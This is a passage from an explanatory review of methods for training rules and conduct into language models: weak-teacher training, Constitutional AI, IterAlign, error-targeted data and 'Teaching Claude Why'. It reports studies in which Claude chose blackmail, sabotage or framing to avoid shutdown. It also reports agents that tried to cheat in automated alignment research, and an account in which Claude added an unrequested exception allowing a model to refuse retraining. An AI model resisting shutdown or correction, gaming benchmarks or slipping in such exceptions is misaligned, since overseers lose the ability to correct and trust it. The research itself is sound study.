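WST needs the large student throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the weak teacher with a frozen copy of the model it started from. The two take turns adding a short passage to the same line of reasoning, and the frozen copy writes the final answer. If the answer is right, training reinforces the teacher's passages. The researchers then replace the frozen copy with a stronger model, without further training. Because the models exchange only text, the stronger one can come from a different developer.

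In the smaller experiment, a teacher with 1.7 billion weights worked with the frozen Qwen3-4B on 128 maths problems and 128 logic questions.

| Teacher working with Qwen3-4B | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Trained beside a frozen copy | 96.1% | 82.8% |

With feedback from the Allspark teacher, the stronger model got two more logic questions right and one fewer maths question, so overall the feedback made almost no difference. Feedback from the other two teachers lowered its scores, and the teacher trained to solve problems alone lowered them most. These results are better evidence that a weak model can learn not to mislead a stronger one than that it can help.

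The larger experiment used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The teacher, Inkling-Small (276 billion weights), raised the best score of Inkling (975 billion weights) from 78.1% to 81.6%, or ten more successful attempts out of 288. With the same teacher, Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points at its medium setting and 5.2 at its full setting.

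Part of those gains may have come from the test procedure. When Kimi or Nemotron worked with the teacher, the software ended the reasoning at a set limit and asked for an answer. When the model worked alone, it had to stop reasoning and answer without being prompted. A model that ran out of space while reasoning would therefore fail alone but still get a chance to answer with the teacher. DeepSeek gained in a similar way from instructions that made it give a final answer. Liang and colleagues didn't test an untrained teacher here, although that comparison was the most useful part of the smaller experiment.

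Inkling-Small may also have been better at these puzzles than Kimi. It has far fewer weights, but it had practised on 904 puzzles of the same kind. If it was better, this would be a specialist helping a larger generalist. That is useful to a developer, but it differs from the case where a supervisor understands the task less well than the model.

OPCD, WST and Allspark all need some measure of success during training but not afterwards. People could therefore train a critic or a teacher on tasks they can mark and then use it on tasks they can't, if its skill carries over. These experiments don't show whether it does, because they tested each method on the kind of task used in training. The nearest evidence comes from work on labels, where Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter still worked on new sets of questions in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice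 questions to chess puzzles.

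## Rules about conduct, and training them into the model

Most of the rules described so far were meant to make a student more accurate. Developers also want rules about conduct, such as refusing to help with a burglary or admitting ignorance. Conduct can't be checked against an answer key the way a percentage can. The best answer to someone who asks how to pick a lock, for example, depends on who is asking, and reasonable people disagree about it.

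### Constitutional AI

The best-known way to train a model with written rules of conduct is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a provocative question, criticises its answer using one of the principles and revises it. Training then makes answers like the revised one more probable. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better, and those choices supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. The principles replace human labels for harmful answers, but people have to write them in advance, so the list may omit problems nobody foresaw.

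### IterAlign

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, had a stronger model write the principles after reading the student's bad answers. Their procedure resembles Concept Distillation with a training step at the end:

1. The researchers send the student *red-teaming* prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. The largest of their three collections has 38,961 conversations.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo judges whether each answer is good or bad.
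3. GPT-4 reads the bad answers, looks for what they have in common and proposes principles.
4. The student checks its answers against each principle in turn and revises them.
5. GPT-3.5-turbo judges the revised answers.
6. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the revised answers more probable, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of prompts.

The students were Llama-2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion weights. For the smaller Vicuna model, the earliest principles were broad, such as never encouraging violence. Later ones were narrower, such as one from the 78th round about doing arithmetic accurately.

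In the main test, the model had to choose the better of two answers to each of roughly 200 questions. The smaller Vicuna model's overall score rose from 75.1% to 81.5%. Its harmlessness score rose from 79.3% to 93.1%, a difference of about eight questions. The 13-billion-weight students gained at most 3.6 points overall. In a separate test, people judged 56% of one student's answers to factual questions satisfactory, up from 28%.

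Chen and colleagues also report that the smaller Llama-2 model overtook a version that Meta had trained on over a million human judgements, by 81.4% to 78.3%. The 81.4% seems to be an error, because it repeats the score from one of the test's four categories, and the four together give about 69%. The model's best overall score was 73.8%, still below that of Meta's version. The researchers trained each student only once per set of prompts and ran no significance tests. Much better models have since replaced all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

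### Who decides that an answer was bad?

In IterAlign, GPT-3.5-turbo judges whether the language of an answer is "positive or negative", with little guidance on what either word means. It found no bad answers left after revision, which Chen and colleagues credit to the students' ability to use the principles in their prompts. But a judge that misses a certain kind of harm will probably miss it both before and after revision, and one that accepts every refusal would also approve of a student that refuses everything.

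One of the published principles suggests that the two stronger models disagreed. It first described the student's message as neutral and free of harmful or unethical language, then advised against favouring any agenda. GPT-3.5-turbo had apparently flagged an answer that GPT-4 judged acceptable, and the procedure turned GPT-4's comment into a principle anyway.

Chen and colleagues argue that discovering principles from data avoids the biases of whoever would otherwise write the constitution, but the method replaces those biases with others. GPT-4 writes the principles, GPT-3.5-turbo selects the answers given to GPT-4, and the people who collected the prompts determined which harms come up. The researchers acknowledge that the student probably can't become much safer than the stronger model.

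A newer approach uses benchmarks to define failure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents devised training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) presents using an objective benchmark as a safeguard against fallible human judgement.

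That safeguard has limits, because someone had to decide what counts as deception in the benchmark. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. A monitoring model also found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs. For well-studied kinds of misbehaviour, using a benchmark is still better than giving a single model a vague instruction to judge by, since other people can inspect the benchmark's questions and dispute its labels.

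### Why not leave the rule in the prompt?

IterAlign's students already gave answers that satisfied the judge when the principles were in their prompts. Training the principles into the students can still help, because a rule in the prompt works only while it is there. Someone who runs an open model can delete the rule, and a user who wants a harmful answer can argue against it. In a long conversation, the rule also becomes a small part of the text the model reads and may lose influence.

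Written rules can be too narrow as well. A rule against blackmail doesn't cover sabotage, so a model could follow it and still do serious harm. Adding a rule for every danger produces a long list, and models follow long lists poorly.

Training can make a model retain a lesson after the written rule is removed from its prompt. But the model may learn only how to respond to cases like those in its training data, rather than the general lesson, so the teacher's contribution to that data matters a great deal. Researchers have compared several kinds of contribution, mostly on maths, coding and general knowledge, where an answer key makes the results easier to measure.

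### Training data aimed at the student's errors

The teacher's most direct option is to turn its diagnosis into exercises. In *LLMs-as-Instructors*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a student on questions about facts, maths and programming, then showed GPT-4 the wrong answers. GPT-4 analysed the errors and wrote up to 9,000 new training examples per round to address them. If a student kept making calculation errors, for example, it would get more questions that require precise calculation. In a second version, GPT-4 also saw three similar questions that the student had answered correctly, so that it could look for the difference.

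Three rounds of the second version raised Mistral-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.4% to 55.1%. When GPT-4 wrote the same amount of training data without seeing Mistral-7B's errors, the average rose to 52.6%. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from training on more GPT-4 data, and about a quarter from aiming that data at the model's errors. Llama-3-8B, which started at 67.7%, gained less than one percentage point from one round.

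The student also forgot things as it learned. By the third round, it was newly failing nearly as many maths questions as it was newly solving. A developer can add a written rule without changing the student's weights, but a weight change that fixes one error may affect any other answer.

### A teacher in the prompt during training

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, wanted a small student to learn from a teacher without imitating it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the student tries each question several times, and training makes the better attempts more probable. A common way to score an attempt is

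advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the student makes four attempts and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, as happens on the questions the student most needs help with, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

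Training the student directly on the teacher's answers would avoid this, but small students can lose other abilities when they imitate a much larger model. Lee and colleagues instead put the teacher's answer in the prompt. For each question that the student gets wrong more than half the time, they build up to two new prompts. In one, they show a correct answer from the teacher beside a wrong answer from the student, in random order and without labels, and tell the student only that one is right. In the other, they list the student's wrong answers and tell it that all of them are wrong. The student then writes new answers, and training uses only those. They bring hard questions back later until the student can usually solve them without help or the store of questions fills up.

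The teacher had 27 billion weights, and the smallest student had 0.8 billion. The student's score on 16 image benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning that also repeated the hard questions. The training questions were all about images, so text and video benchmarks measure how well the lessons carried over. On those, the student gained 6.8 points, while direct imitation of the teacher lowered its score by 2.5 points.

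A test with a 2-billion-weight student shows why the unlabelled pair matters. When the prompt contained only the correct answer, the student copied it in 87% of attempts, according to GPT-6 Astra. It did very well on those prompts from the start, but after training it scored lower on ordinary questions than with reinforcement learning alone. With the unlabelled pair, it copied 14% of the time and scored higher. In the jacket example, "the answer is $100" would have the same fault as showing the correct answer alone.

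The teacher in this method never explains an error. The student has to find the difference between the two answers itself, so the results don't show whether adding a diagnosis would help. The method also needs an answer key, both to choose the teacher's answers and to reward the student's. As in *On-policy critique distillation*, described earlier, the extra text appears only during training.

### A diagnosis that directs a worked solution

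Universal Textual Teaching, the method behind the Primers that Lu and Wang compared with training, does not change any weights. This section includes it because its experiments measure what the teacher's diagnosis adds to a lesson.

When the student fails a problem, the teacher reads the problem and the feedback on the attempt, and names the main gap in the student's knowledge or reasoning. It then writes a worked solution that emphasises what would close that gap. If the solution is correct, the teacher uses it to revise the Primer. The student tries the same batch of problems with the old and new versions, and the new version replaces the old only if the student does at least as well with it.

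The Primer led on Olympiad maths, and it also beat the best of the four training methods at writing programs for graphics processors, by 50.0% to 41.8%. To measure how much the diagnosis contributed, Lu and Wang removed it and asked the teacher directly for a solution. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the student, accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 56.0% to 48.8%, while accuracy on the problems used to write the Primer rose from 65.3% to 72.4%. Without a diagnosis, the teacher may have put more material specific to those problems into the Primer.

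The difference on the held-out problems is only six answers out of 84, so the evidence that diagnosis helps is weak. Accepting every new version of the Primer lowered accuracy more, to 39.3%, so testing the text apparently mattered more in this experiment than diagnosing the errors.

The Primer could also harm the student's existing abilities. On maths problems that the student already solved at least as often as the teacher, accuracy fell by 9.2 points in one pairing and 14.2 in another. A developer can undo that harm by deleting the Primer, which isn't possible once its contents have been trained into the weights.

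### Examples or reasons?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether lessons about conduct generalise better when they include reasons. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 chose misconduct in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

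To correct the model's behavior, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. They then produced a second set of responses with an extra instruction in the prompt to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model had to learn from the responses alone. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more than those in the first set, which often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

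In the third set, the user faces the dilemma instead and asks the AI for advice. The AI explains what to do and why. Claude wrote each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave and why.

| What the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22% |
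| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users, before the rewriting step | 19% |
| Advice to users, after the rewriting step | about 1% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the AI behaved well in both sets of responses. The last two rows show that advice to users had little effect by itself, and that most of the improvement came from rewriting the responses to fit the constitution. But the rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways, so the improvement may not be due to better reasons alone.

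Training on 3 million tokens of advice data achieved the same result as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the tests. The advice data also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct on held-out audits. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore hide a problem by removing the symptom the test detects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

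Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data, although Claude Opus 4 was more capable, because Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct in these dilemmas. Sonnet 4 was therefore both teacher and student. It didn't need a stronger model to explain its errors because the constitution supplied the guidance, but people had to decide what the constitution should say and write it.

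The evidence is limited because Anthropic tested its own models in a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards, and they warn that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

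Both accounts can be right. Training on reasons generalised better than training on near-copies of the tests, but it could still leave many situations uncovered. The earlier experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and good results on those models are weak evidence about the behaviour of much more capable models in long, unsupervised tasks. A developer who trains a rule of conduct into a model should therefore test the model on situations that look nothing like the training data.

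### What is lost when a rule becomes a change in weights

A person can read a rule in a prompt, question it and delete it. Once the rule is trained into a model's weights, nobody can read it directly. The developer still has the original text, but it shows only what the training was meant to teach. The model may have learned a narrower lesson. Training on a teacher model's text can also pass on traits that a reader wouldn't notice in it, as in subliminal learning.

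Researchers have partial substitutes for reading the rule. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions helped auditors discover that Claude sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is faithful. Each description also covers only what the model is processing at one moment, which is much less useful to an auditor than a list of the rules the model has learned.

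What a model learns in training is also hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the same is true of rules, a model trained to drop a bad rule could still retain it, and a later prompt could bring it back.

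Training rules into the model also makes them harder to test separately. With a playbook, a developer can delete one rule and run the student again, as Melcer and colleagues did to find the false rule about logic puzzles. If the student has been trained on thousands of examples, the developer would have to remove the ones that teach the rule and train it again, and every example might teach that rule.

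A mistake in the text is therefore much easier to fix before training. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would train a model to accept human correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining in the tests, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. This is one person's account on a web forum, and it doesn't establish that the exception caused the failure. But the exception was a single sentence in the instructions for generating the documents, and anyone who read those instructions before training could have deleted it.
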